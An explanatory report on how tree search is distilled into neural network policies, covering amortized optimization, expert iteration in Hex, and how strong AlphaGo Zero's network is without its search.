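# Search distilled into a policy: can a trained network gain the benefits of lookahead without searching?

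## What search does and what it means to distil it

Programs that play board games have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They try out moves and replies on a simulated board, score the resulting positions, and play the move that leads to the best one. This is slow, because the number of continuations multiplies with every move ahead. A neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers tuned on examples, can output a move in a few milliseconds. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses both. During training, it runs a slow search on the positions it reaches and trains a network to predict what the search chose. The network then guides later searches, but it can also play without search.

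Researchers call this transfer distillation. LeCun (2022), in slides for a colloquium, used the programming term "compiling". In his description, a slow planning cycle finds the best sequence of actions, and those actions become the training targets for a fast policy. Only part of the search's strength survives the transfer, and the cases in this report measure how much.

### A search in a game with six stones

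Put six stones on a table. Two players take turns, each removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

An explicit search needs three parts to find the right move here. The *world model* takes a pile and a move and returns the pile that remains, which in this game is subtraction. The *evaluator* scores positions. An empty pile is worth 1 to the player who emptied it and 0 to the other. The *selection loop* compares the scored lines and chooses which of them to follow further and which move to play. If the player to move takes three stones, three remain and the opponent takes them all. If the player takes one, five remain, and the opponent can take one to leave four. Four stones is a lost position for the player who must move, because any move leaves one, two or three stones, all of which the other player can take. Taking two leaves the opponent in that position,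 so the loop chooses two.

A search that plays every line to the end goes through 24 complete games from six stones and 121,415 from twenty. Chess and Go programs cannot search every line to the end, so they stop early and use a *value function*, which estimates how well a position will turn out. They also search some branches more than others. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method AlphaZero uses, grows its tree of moves by returning more often to branches that have scored well so far.

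Planners in robotics can have the same three parts. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes planners in which one component proposes candidate behaviours, a world model predicts the consequence of each, and a score ranks them. Each candidate requires a simulated run, so the time between two motor commands limits how many the robot can consider. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues for keeping the world model, which describes what would happen, conceptually separate from the planner, which chooses. Someone who lumps them together cannot tell whether a bad decision came from wrong predictions or from a wrong objective. The stone game shows why the separation is useful. If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last stone *loses*, the world model and the loop stay the same and only the evaluator changes. With six stones left, the search now takes one instead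 of two.

A *policy*, by contrast, is a function from a situation to a probability for each available action. Given six stones, a trained policy might output 5% for taking one, 90% for taking two and 5% for taking three, without necessarily representing the pile of four that taking two would leave. A lookup table would be enough for small piles, and a formula works for any pile: divide the number of stones by four and take as many stones as the remainder (if the remainder is zero, the position is lost and any move will do). From 102 stones, the formula immediately and correctly gives two. So in this game a policy can get the full benefit of search for any pile without searching. Under the reversed rule, though, the same policy plays a losing move from six stones, and it has no evaluator that anyone could change to correct it.

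Chess presumably has no remainder rule, but it may have a great many partial ones, and a network can store a lot of them.

Some networks output a value instead of move probabilities. A program can run such a network once for every legal move and play the move that scores highest. Researchers also count this as searchless play, because the program builds no tree.

### Direct and amortized optimization

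Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, drew the general distinction behind this example, with terms from Bayesian statistics. A *direct* optimizer applies its computing power to the situation in front of it, at the moment the situation comes up. An *amortized* optimizer learns, from a dataset of situations and good solutions, a function that maps one straight to the other, and afterwards it only evaluates that function. For choosing moves, one can write the two like this:

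Direct: move(s) = the action a that maximizes J(a, s)

Amortized: find the parameters φ that minimize the average of L(solution(s), f(s, φ)) over the dataset; from then on, move(s) = f(s, φ)

Here s is the situation, J is the objective, f is the network, and L is the penalty for a mismatch between the network's output and the solution in the dataset. Millidge's own formulas are about fitting a probability distribution. A commenter on the post objected that this seemed odd when the main example was planning, and the version above is closer to what the commenter proposed. The direct optimizer optimizes over actions again for every new s, while the amortized optimizer optimizes over φ and finishes before the first game starts.

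To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the computing sense of the word to research on statistical inference. In Amos's example, an image model has to solve a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems. Solving them from scratch takes 8 seconds, while a trained network outputs solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. The second figure leaves out the computation already spent on training the network.

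At run time, a direct optimizer must run a new search for every decision, and deeper searches take more computation. An amortized optimizer makes a single pass through the network however hard the position is, but it needs training data. In Millidge's example, a chess program built on MCTS can become arbitrarily strong given only the rules and a very large amount of computation, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games.

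Direct and amortized optimizers also differ when computation is unlimited. A direct optimizer then finds the solution that is optimal according to its world model and evaluator. If those are wrong, that solution may not be optimal in the actual game. An amortized optimizer converges, in Millidge's account, to the best possible statistical description of its training data. Suppose the dataset for the stone game comes from a player who blunders one time in ten from six stones. With unlimited training, a policy learned from that dataset would blunder at the same rate, while unlimited search would take two stones every time.

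Another commenter pointed out that this contrast assumes a fixed dataset. Someone with unlimited computation could use it to generate more and better data, which would move the limit. The objection is a good one, especially for AlphaZero, whose search keeps producing new solutions for the network to learn from. Millidge's limit describes what a network can extract from given data, so it doesn't limit a training process that also improves the data.

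Most serious systems mix the two. Millidge describes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as direct at its core with heavy use of amortization, since its networks supply candidate moves to the search and estimate the value of positions where the search stops. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A commenter there asked how they differ, given that a language model that always outputs its most probable word is also picking a maximum. The difference is that the language model picks the largest of several numbers its network has already produced, while a search compares the scores of futures that the program has worked out.

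### The amortization gap

A function that must serve every situation will usually do a little worse in each one than an optimizer that works on that one alone. The loss is the *amortization gap*:

gap(s) = [the maximum over p of J(p, s)] − J(π(s), s)

Here π(s) is the learned mapping's output in situation s, p ranges over all possible outputs, and J is the objective. In this example, J is the chance of winning from six stones against a perfect opponent, assuming no mistakes afterwards. The best achievable value is 1. The policy above plays the winning move with probability 0.90, so the gap is 0.10. If the program always plays the policy's top choice, the gap is zero. If we reverse the rule about the last stone but leave the original policy unchanged, the gap is 0.95.

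Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap and separated it from another loss easily confused with it. They studied image models in which a network predicts the parameters of a probability distribution for each picture. The prediction can fall short because no distribution of the permitted shape fits the picture (the *approximation gap*), or because the network failed to output the best distribution of that shape (the *amortization gap*). To separate the two, they optimized the parameters for each picture individually and compared the result with the network's prediction. With the simplest shape, the approximation gap on handwritten digits was 1.43 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability) and the amortization gap was 1.34. A larger prediction network reduced the amortization gap on digits only to 1.11. In these experiments,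 the amortization gap was largest on the hardest data, a simplified set of colour photographs, where it was 37.47 nats and the approximation gap was 14.75.

For board games the approximation gap mostly disappears, because a network that outputs a probability for every legal move can in principle assign nearly all the probability to the right one. But nobody can compute the best achievable result in most chess or Go positions, so experimenters compare the network with the search it was trained to imitate, or with a stronger engine. The search used for training falls short of perfect play by an unknown amount.

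*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) found a measurable gap between the actions output by policies for simulated robots and the best available actions, but the gap had only a minor effect on the robots' final performance. It mostly harmed exploration during training, because the policy sampled too few of the good actions.

According to Amos, pure amortization tends to work best when solutions are predictable and don't have too many dimensions, and when the range of situations is not too wide. Its methods also usually assume that the solution changes smoothly with the situation. Chess tactics fit that assumption poorly, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder.

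### Ratings

In games, most of the evidence comes as Elo ratings. The Elo scale converts a difference in rating into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 50%. For a player rated 412 points below the opponent, d is −412, the power of ten comes to about 10.7, and the expected score is 1/11.7, or about 8.5%. That is eight or nine points from a hundred games.

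The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating in a pool of players leaves each prediction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and every pool has its own. Ratings can therefore be compared only within a pool. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2600 for the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, playing without its search. That rating comes from the online server Lichess, so it isn't comparable to a 2600 from a tournament federation or a list of computer engines, let alone one from Go.

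### Distilled policy, lookahead, internal search

People often confuse distilled policies, lookahead and internal search, partly because the terms describe different sorts of thing. A *distilled policy* is a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a slower process, whatever the network itself computes. *Lookahead* is any computation that uses information about future states. An *internal search* would be a world model, evaluator and selection loop all running in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. A distilled policy might contain only shortcuts like the remainder rule, or it might contain lookahead or a search. All of these produce the same move from six stones.

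Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction between lookahead and search. They looked for lookahead along a single line of play in Leela's network, and they list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

One clue to which of these possibilities is true is whether a network plays better when it gets more computation per move. Some networks repeat their internal computation several times before they act, and an experimenter can add repetitions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of this kind that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Such networks were already known to benefit from extra computation, but Bush and colleagues point out that this only partly answers the question, because another mechanism might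 produce the same improvement. For example, a network that gradually refines a single guess would also improve. The test also doesn't apply to the many networks that have a fixed number of steps.

More direct evidence comes from looking for future states inside the network. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the network's activations to predict, say, the move after next. Because a probe can learn to solve the problem by itself, they compare it with one trained on a randomly initialized network's activations, or just the raw board. Then they alter the activations in question and check whether the chosen move changes. Without that last step, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A network with a working lookahead mechanism may still not follow it when choosing a move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes learned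 priors that override lookahead in a chess network.

Neither kind of evidence establishes a selection loop. That would require showing that the network represents several candidate lines, attaches something like a score to each, and chooses differently when an experimenter changes the scores. There is some evidence for parts of this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that Leela's network considers more than one sequence of moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of a learned world model in a Sokoban network, along with a mechanism that prunes a failing plan so that another can emerge. Bush and colleagues set a standard somewhat below full search, counting a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and its plans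 influence its actions.

The remaining test is to change the goal. A search pursues a new objective as soon as it is given a new evaluator. Marino and colleagues argue that a one-pass policy cannot do this, because the objective affects it only during training. (They call the one-pass policy "direct amortization", which belongs on the *amortized* side of Millidge's distinction.) Their alternative network receives feedback from the objective while it is working out the action, and it could adapt to a value estimator that it had not trained with. The new goal must be absent from training, because a policy trained on both versions of the stone game, with a flag to mark which rule applies, can respond perfectly to the flag by storing two rules.

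### The question

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the standard name for a network that contains a search, *mesa-optimizer*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is an optimizer. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, because the mesa-optimizer is one level below the training procedure, which is also an optimizer. The definition depends on internal structure and not on behaviour, so the remainder rule is not a mesa-optimizer even though it plays the stone game perfectly. A network whose training had produced a search over piles of stones would be one, even if it played badly.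 AlphaZero's tree search does not count, because programmers wrote it. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, notes that the definition deliberately covers only optimization by selecting among candidates, and leaves out systems that steer towards a result as they go, as a thermostat does.

Training a network on the results of a search gives it the answers without requiring it to search. If the network can store those answers, or rules that reproduce them, why would training lead it to learn a search of its own?

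## Expert iteration in Hex: how search results become a policy

Hex is a two-player game on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and the first to join their two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins. A finished chain blocks every chain the opponent could make, so there are no draws. The rules are simple and a computer can simulate games very quickly, but playing well is hard. According to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), computers overtook people on large boards only in 2020.

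*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced *expert iteration* using Hex on a 9×9 board. A tree search (the expert) finds good moves for many positions, and a neural network (the apprentice) learns to predict them. The expert then uses the apprentice to guide its next searches, which produces better moves for the apprentice to learn from.

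### The Hex experiment

The first expert was plain MCTS, with no network, running 10,000 simulations per move. A simulation is one trip down the tree, ending with an estimate of the position reached. Plain MCTS gets that estimate by playing the game out with quick, largely random moves. The apprentice was a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over the board. After training on the expert's choices, it won 87 of its 162 games against the expert without any search of its own. Two equal players could easily produce that 54% win rate by luck, so the apprentice was roughly as strong as the expert.

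A copy can be as good as the expert it imitates, plausibly because the expert's mistakes are partly random. For instance, a policy copied from the stone-game player who blunders one time in ten never blunders if the program always plays the policy's top choice. Random playouts also err in different directions in different positions, and a network fitted to many searches can average out some of these errors.

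Anthony, Tian and Barber then used the apprentice to guide the search. The apprentice alone had only matched its teacher, plain MCTS, but the guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS, a difference of about 600 Elo points.

They also found that expert iteration produced a stronger Hex player than REINFORCE, a standard *policy gradient* method that uses no search. In REINFORCE, a network plays games by sampling moves from its own probabilities. Training then makes the moves it played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Since a game's result applies equally to dozens of moves, training reinforces blunders in won games and discourages good moves in lost ones, and it takes a great many games for these errors to cancel. The network also can't learn from a good move until it happens to sample it. A search evaluates each position separately and compares the alternatives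 there, including some that the network would rarely have sampled.

The finished agent, which began training with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules, then played MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. It won 75.3%, 59.3% and 55.6% of its games against three settings of the program. (An earlier version of the paper misidentified the opponent as MoHex 2.0.) The agent searched during these games, so the percentages don't measure the distilled policy by itself.

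DeepMind arrived at the same loop independently with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that appeared later in 2017 and preceded AlphaZero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) call its search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually produces much better move probabilities than the network does alone. They started with random weights, dropped the random playouts, and used a single network for both move probabilities and value estimates.

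### One round of the loop

Most later programs follow AlphaGo Zero's version. For any position, the network outputs a probability P(a) for each move a, called the *prior*, and a value v that estimates how the game will end. For every move in the tree, the search stores the prior, the number of visits n(a), and the average value Q(a) of the positions it has reached through that move.

Each simulation begins with *selection*. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

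score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

until it leaves the tree. N is the total number of visits to the moves in that position, and c is a constant. This is the PUCT rule (for "predictor" and "upper confidence bound applied to trees"). The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit to the move. A move with a poor prior can still win the search over if its Q turns out high. The original Hex expert used an older formula with a similar bonus for the network's favourites.

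When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, *expansion* adds that position, and *evaluation* runs the network on it once to get priors for its moves and a value v. *Backup* then carries v back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the evaluations beneath it, from the point of view of the player who made the move.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. It then sampled its move according to each option's share of the visits at the root, π(a) = n(a)/N, and stored these shares as the training label. The counts could be raised to a power before sampling to make the choice more or less random. When the game ended, the program added the result z to every stored position, +1 if the player to move there won and −1 otherwise.

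Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here p(a) is the network's current probability for the move. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is the *cross-entropy* between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The updated network then guides the searches in the next batch of games. Its priors now favour the moves that earlier searches settled on, so the new searches spend fewer simulations rediscovering them and more on what comes afterwards.

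### What the label leaves out

Anthony, Tian and Barber trained one network on labels that recorded only the move the search chose, and another on labels that recorded each move's share of the visits. The network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. If the search divided its visits 48 to 45 between two moves, a label with only the chosen move marks the runner-up as wrong, while the shares show that the choice was close.

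The visit shares record only the conclusion of the search. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) describes the apprentice's training example as the position, the visit shares at the root and the eventual result. The program discards everything below the root, including the replies the search considered, the line that refuted a tempting move and the value estimates. In Go, this reduces a tree built by 1,600 simulations to at most 362 shares, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A share of 79% could come from a forced win fifteen moves deep, or from a move that looked good and that the search didn't refute. The network has to learn its own method of predicting the targets from the position, and the loss doesn't depend on which method it learns.

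Matching the search is also a slightly different goal from getting a good result. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, kept the same network and search but trained the network directly for the score, which gave higher scores in single-agent tasks.

### Visit counts as a compromise

It isn't obvious why anyone should train on visits, when the search has a value estimate for every move it tried. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that the visit shares approximate the solution of a well-defined problem, which is to choose new probabilities y(a) that maximize

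Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. Taken alone, it would put all the probability on the move with the highest Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y has moved away from the prior, and λ sets the price of moving. The solution is

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), with λ = c · √N / (number of actions + N)

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. For long searches λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the more simulations there are, the more the result depends on the values and the less on the prior.

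Rewriting the PUCT rule shows where the formula comes from. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move to avoid dividing by zero. A move's score then equals Q(a) + λ · P(a)/(share of visits so far). Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, which raises that move's share and so lowers its score. After many simulations, all the scores are close to a common level, α. Setting the score equal to α and solving for the share gives the formula above.

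Take three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose their values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 and stay fixed, so the network has the ranking badly wrong. With c = 1.25 and N = 100, λ is 1.25 × 10/103, or 0.1214. The α that makes the three probabilities sum to 1 is 0.6154, and the target is

A: 0.1214 × 0.60 / (0.6154 − 0.1) = 0.14

B: 0.1214 × 0.30 / (0.6154 − 0.1) = 0.07

C: 0.1214 × 0.10 / (0.6154 − 0.6) = 0.79

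The selection rule itself, applied 100 times to these numbers, visits A 14 times, B 7 times and C 79 times. It tries C first because of C's value. The second simulation goes to A, whose score is then 0.85 against 0.66 for C, but A's bonus soon shrinks. By the end, the scores of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.62, close to the common level of 0.6154.

Now suppose that the network learns this target perfectly and that the program runs the same search again, with the target as the new prior:

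| | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| After one round | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| After two rounds | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| After three rounds | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.992 | 0.596 |

The average value rises by 0.34, then by 0.08, then by 0.02. The gains shrink because the average can't exceed 0.6, the value of C, and each round closes about four-fifths of the remaining gap. The fraction is roughly constant because each round multiplies the probability still on A and B by λ/(α − 0.1), which is 0.24 in the first round and settles just below 0.20.

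A single search with 10,000 simulations from the original prior would give C 0.98. Three rounds of 100 simulations give slightly more if the network learns each target fully. In practice it won't, but it also applies part of what it learns to similar positions, which a search doesn't do.

After a few rounds, the policy has learned almost everything it can from these values, and further progress requires better ones, which a real loop produces. The improved policy plays better games, whose results retrain the value estimates, and sharper priors further down the tree let the next search explore more of what follows each move. If a later search finds a strong reply to C that earlier ones missed, C's value drops and the policy has to change again.

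### Policy gradients in place of the tree

MCTS depends on returning to the same positions many times, which rarely happens in games with dice or an enormous number of moves. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with temporary changes to the network. The program makes a working copy of its policy network, then picks the first move of each simulation with the PUCT rule and samples later moves from the copy until it reaches a sequence it hasn't tried before. The value network scores the final position. A REINFORCE step then adjusts the copy to make those moves more probable if the score was good and less probable if it was bad. To save time, the program updates only the copy's last layers.

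This is still an explicit search, with the rules of Hex as its world model, a value network as its evaluator and a loop that selects among first moves, but it stores what it learns in network weights. It uses the same kind of update that had performed poorly compared with expert iteration when a network learned from whole games. Here the update is applied to the current position and uses a value estimate after a few moves instead of the game's final result. Distillation then transfers what was learned to the permanent network.

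With 800 simulations per move, policy gradient search was on average about 20 Elo points weaker than MCTS and about 65 stronger than a simpler search that never adapts its simulations. These differences grew when each search was the expert in a training loop, because each round built on the previous round's labels. MCTS trained the strongest network. An agent that trained and played with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0 375 games to 273, while an agent that used the simpler search lost 540 to 108.

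Anthony and colleagues also played each network without search against the same network with search. The following gaps are for MCTS with 800 simulations, and the last column converts them into an expected score for the network without search.

| Network | Board | Elo gained from MCTS | Network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient search as expert, epoch 10 of 450 | 9×9 | 481 | 6% |
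| The same run, epoch 230 | 9×9 | 244 | 20% |
| The same run, epoch 450 | 9×9 | 171 | 27% |
| MCTS as expert, end of training | 9×9 | 123 | 33% |
| MCTS as expert, end of training | 13×13 | 269 | 18% |

Search improves the network's play less and less as training proceeds, as one would expect if the network is learning what the search finds. Some of this decline may come from the test, which started games from every possible first move. Many first moves give one side a large advantage, so two strong players will tend to win one game each from such an opening, whichever is better. Even so, the fully trained networks playing without search lost about two in three games against the same networks with search on the small board, and more than four in five on the larger one.

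Jones trained AlphaZero agents on the same 9×9 board to measure how far training can replace search. For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent needed about fifteen times less computation during play to keep its rating. This rate stayed fairly steady down to a search tree with a single node, which is essentially the network playing alone. The result surprised Jones, who had expected improvement through search to take much less computation than improvement through training. On reflection, Jones thought the key distinction was that a search has to optimize only for the current position, while training has to optimize over all the positions that might come up. This is the same distinction as the one between direct and amortized optimization.

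### What stops the loop short of perfect play

On a small enough board, the loop can reach nearly perfect play. Jones's best agents, using 64-node searches, broke even on 9×9 against MoHex, which can play perfectly on that board. They reached this level after just under three hours of training on one graphics card. MoHex evidently needs enough time to play perfectly, since the version that lost to policy gradient search had only 10,000 simulations per move. In larger games, and in some small ones, the loop stops improving play at a weaker level.

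One cause is that the search is too short. On an empty Go board, 50 simulations leave at least 312 of the 362 possible moves unvisited, and each of those moves gets a label of zero, however good it is. Grill and colleagues also point out that when a search finds a strong continuation late, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. They tested the exact formula as a replacement for the counts in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own world model. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with 5 simulations per move, the exact version did much better, mainly because it gave the network better labels. From about 24 simulations per move, the two performed comparably.

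A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, addresses the same weakness. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes its search as sampling a limited set of candidate moves and eliminating the weaker ones in stages until one is left. The label comes from value estimates, and the value network supplies these for moves the search never tried.

The improvement in the worked example depends on the values being correct. Suppose C is really worth 0 and the estimate of 0.6 is a mistake. Then the original prior is worth 0.09 on average, and the "improved" policy is worth 0.02. The policy got worse even though the search and the training both worked as designed. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) notes that shifting probability towards moves with higher values guarantees a better policy only when the values are exact. The paper's update rule discounts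 each move's estimated advantage according to how uncertain it is, and it improved results in tests that included Gumbel AlphaZero in chess and 9×9 Go.

The loop can correct such mistakes. The program will now play C often and lose, and the losses will lower the estimate. But this can be slow, because a game provides a separate policy label for every move and only one result, which all its positions share. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that having so few independent results slows the training of the value function, and therefore the improvement of the policy.

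The correction never comes if the program doesn't reach the position. Programs usually mix random noise into the prior at the root during training, so that self-play occasionally tries moves to which the network gives low probability. In their Hex runs, Anthony and colleagues gave the noise a weight of 25%. Noise helps less with positions deep in the game, which come up only if both sides happen to play towards them. Trudeau and Bowling therefore start some self-play games from such positions instead of the opening. Oren and colleagues show why neglected positions matter even to a program that seldom reaches them. If training improves the policy on only some positions, the best it can do amounts to solving a smaller game made up of those positions, with estimated values replacing everything outside it. Errors in those estimates can therefore distort decisions within the smaller game.

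The network may also be too small to represent what the search finds. Jones trained about 200 models, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and each run improved until it reached a plateau. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, estimated from experiments with Connect Four and Pentago that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. Their estimate assumes that the pattern carries over to Go, chess and shogi, which they did not test.

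Measuring how far the loop falls short of perfect play requires a game with a solver that can compute the best moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two such games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it with everything below and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. Players trained with ordinary AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in Connect Four, 60.9% in Chomp on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. In each of the three settings, all 60 games contained at least one mistake. The Connect Four figure may slightly understate the quality of play, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so a slower win could count as an error.

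On square Chomp boards, the same training produced a network that chose the solver's move on every winning turn of the sample games. A player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Like the remainder rule in the stone game, this method needs no search, but it stops working if the board has one extra row or column.

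Kong and colleagues then left the self-play and search unchanged and added the solver's answers to the policy's training labels. On the 10×11 board, all 60 games became perfect, and agreement on 35 randomly generated positions rose from 40% to 83%. On 9×10, 34 of the 60 games were perfect. In Connect Four, agreement rose only to 84.9%, and there were still no perfect games. On the 10×11 board, at least, the network had enough capacity to learn the right moves, but the search had not been finding them.

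## AlphaGo Zero: what the network can do without its search

Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to a fully trained network on a full-sized 19×19 Go board, compared with 120 to 270 points on small Hex boards. The Go figure comes from a tournament in the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which Silver and colleagues entered the network as a separate player, without search.

The network was the larger of the two that DeepMind trained. It had about 80 layers and learned from 29 million games of self-play over 40 days. The full program searched for five seconds per move on a single machine. The "raw" network ran once per move and played the move it gave the highest probability. Three other versions of AlphaGo took part, all using search. AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016.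 AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

The researchers tied their ratings to the scale in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo. The table can therefore include that paper's ratings for Fan Hui, the commercial program Crazy Stone, and the first AlphaGo's policy network playing alone. The values in the last column come from the Elo formula.

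| Player | Search | Elo | Raw network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 | 0.003% |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | no | 3,055 | – |
| Fan Hui | human | 2,908 | 70% |
| Crazy Stone | yes | 1,929 | 99.8% |
| First AlphaGo's policy network | no | 1,517 | 99.99% |

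The gap between the full program and its network is 2,130 rating points, which corresponds to one win for the network in about 211,000 games. (The paper's rating formula has *e* in place of 10, which would make it one in 206, but the paper also equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which is consistent with 10.) Nobody played that many games, so the figure depends on a chain of opponents with ratings in between, and on the assumption that rating differences add up along the chain. One link can be checked against a separate match with longer thinking times. The ratings imply an 87% chance of AlphaGo Zero beating AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 of the 100 games in that match.

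The rating gap also overstates how far the network fell short of the search it was trained to imitate. In self-play, that search ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The player rated 5,185 had five seconds per move, enough for about 20,000 simulations at the same speed, so it searched about twelve times as long.

### Professional level, and 2,000 points short

The raw network's rating puts it somewhat above Fan Hui and well below the best players of the time. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol suggests that he was about 240 points weaker than the program, which puts him near 3,500, though five games give only a rough estimate. At that rating, he would have lost about 7% of his games against the raw network. These comparisons rely on games between programs, and a person who looked for weaknesses in the network might have done better against it than the ratings suggest.

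It is fair to say that the network played at a professional level with a single pass, and that search supplied most of the full program's margin over professionals. The network's share of the program's strength depends on the baseline, because Elo has no natural zero. The full program was rated 2,277 points above Fan Hui, and the network alone accounts for 147 of those points, or about 6%. The full program was rated 4,754 points above GnuGo, an older program rated 431, and the network accounts for 55% of that lead.

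In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview, the robotics researcher Eric Jang calls it "very mysterious" that a ten-layer network can amortize such a deep search. Part of the explanation is that the network only has to predict which moves the search visited most, not reproduce the whole tree. Some of the search's conclusions are still hard to predict without searching. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned so late about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human beginners learn. A ladder is easy to follow move by move, but a single distant stone can change the result. Programmers gave the first AlphaGo's policy network the result of a small ladder search as one of its inputs.

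Between the first AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the network playing alone improved by 1,538 points. The full program improved by 2,295 points, counting from the single-machine version of the first AlphaGo, so the gap between network and program grew from 1,373 points to 2,130. The programs differ in many ways, but a larger gap isn't surprising, because the network guides the search and a better network therefore improves the search too. In Hex the gap shrank during training, probably because play on the 9×9 board was approaching perfection, so search could add little.

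The network that plays best alone isn't always the best one for guiding a search. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's standard policy network without search, but only 5% inside the search. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the program could examine far fewer positions.

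### How much training replaces a search

Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had snapshots for the same board play each other, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in all. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. The improvement was smooth, without the sudden jumps that Jones thought might indicate that a network had discovered some key insight.

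To get the exchange rate, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search during play from a single node to 512. One can write the result, fifteen times less computation during play for ten times more training, as

computation needed during play ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18)

because log 15 / log 10 is 1.18. For a network of fixed size, a hundred times more training replaces a tree of about 225 nodes, and 200 times more replaces the largest tree tested.

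Training more in order to search less saves compute overall only if the agent plays enough moves. Suppose training takes T units of compute and each move with search takes m. Training ten times as much uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of m on every move, so it breaks even after about 9.6 × T/m moves. If the original training took as much compute as a billion moves with search, the break-even point would be about 9.6 billion moves.

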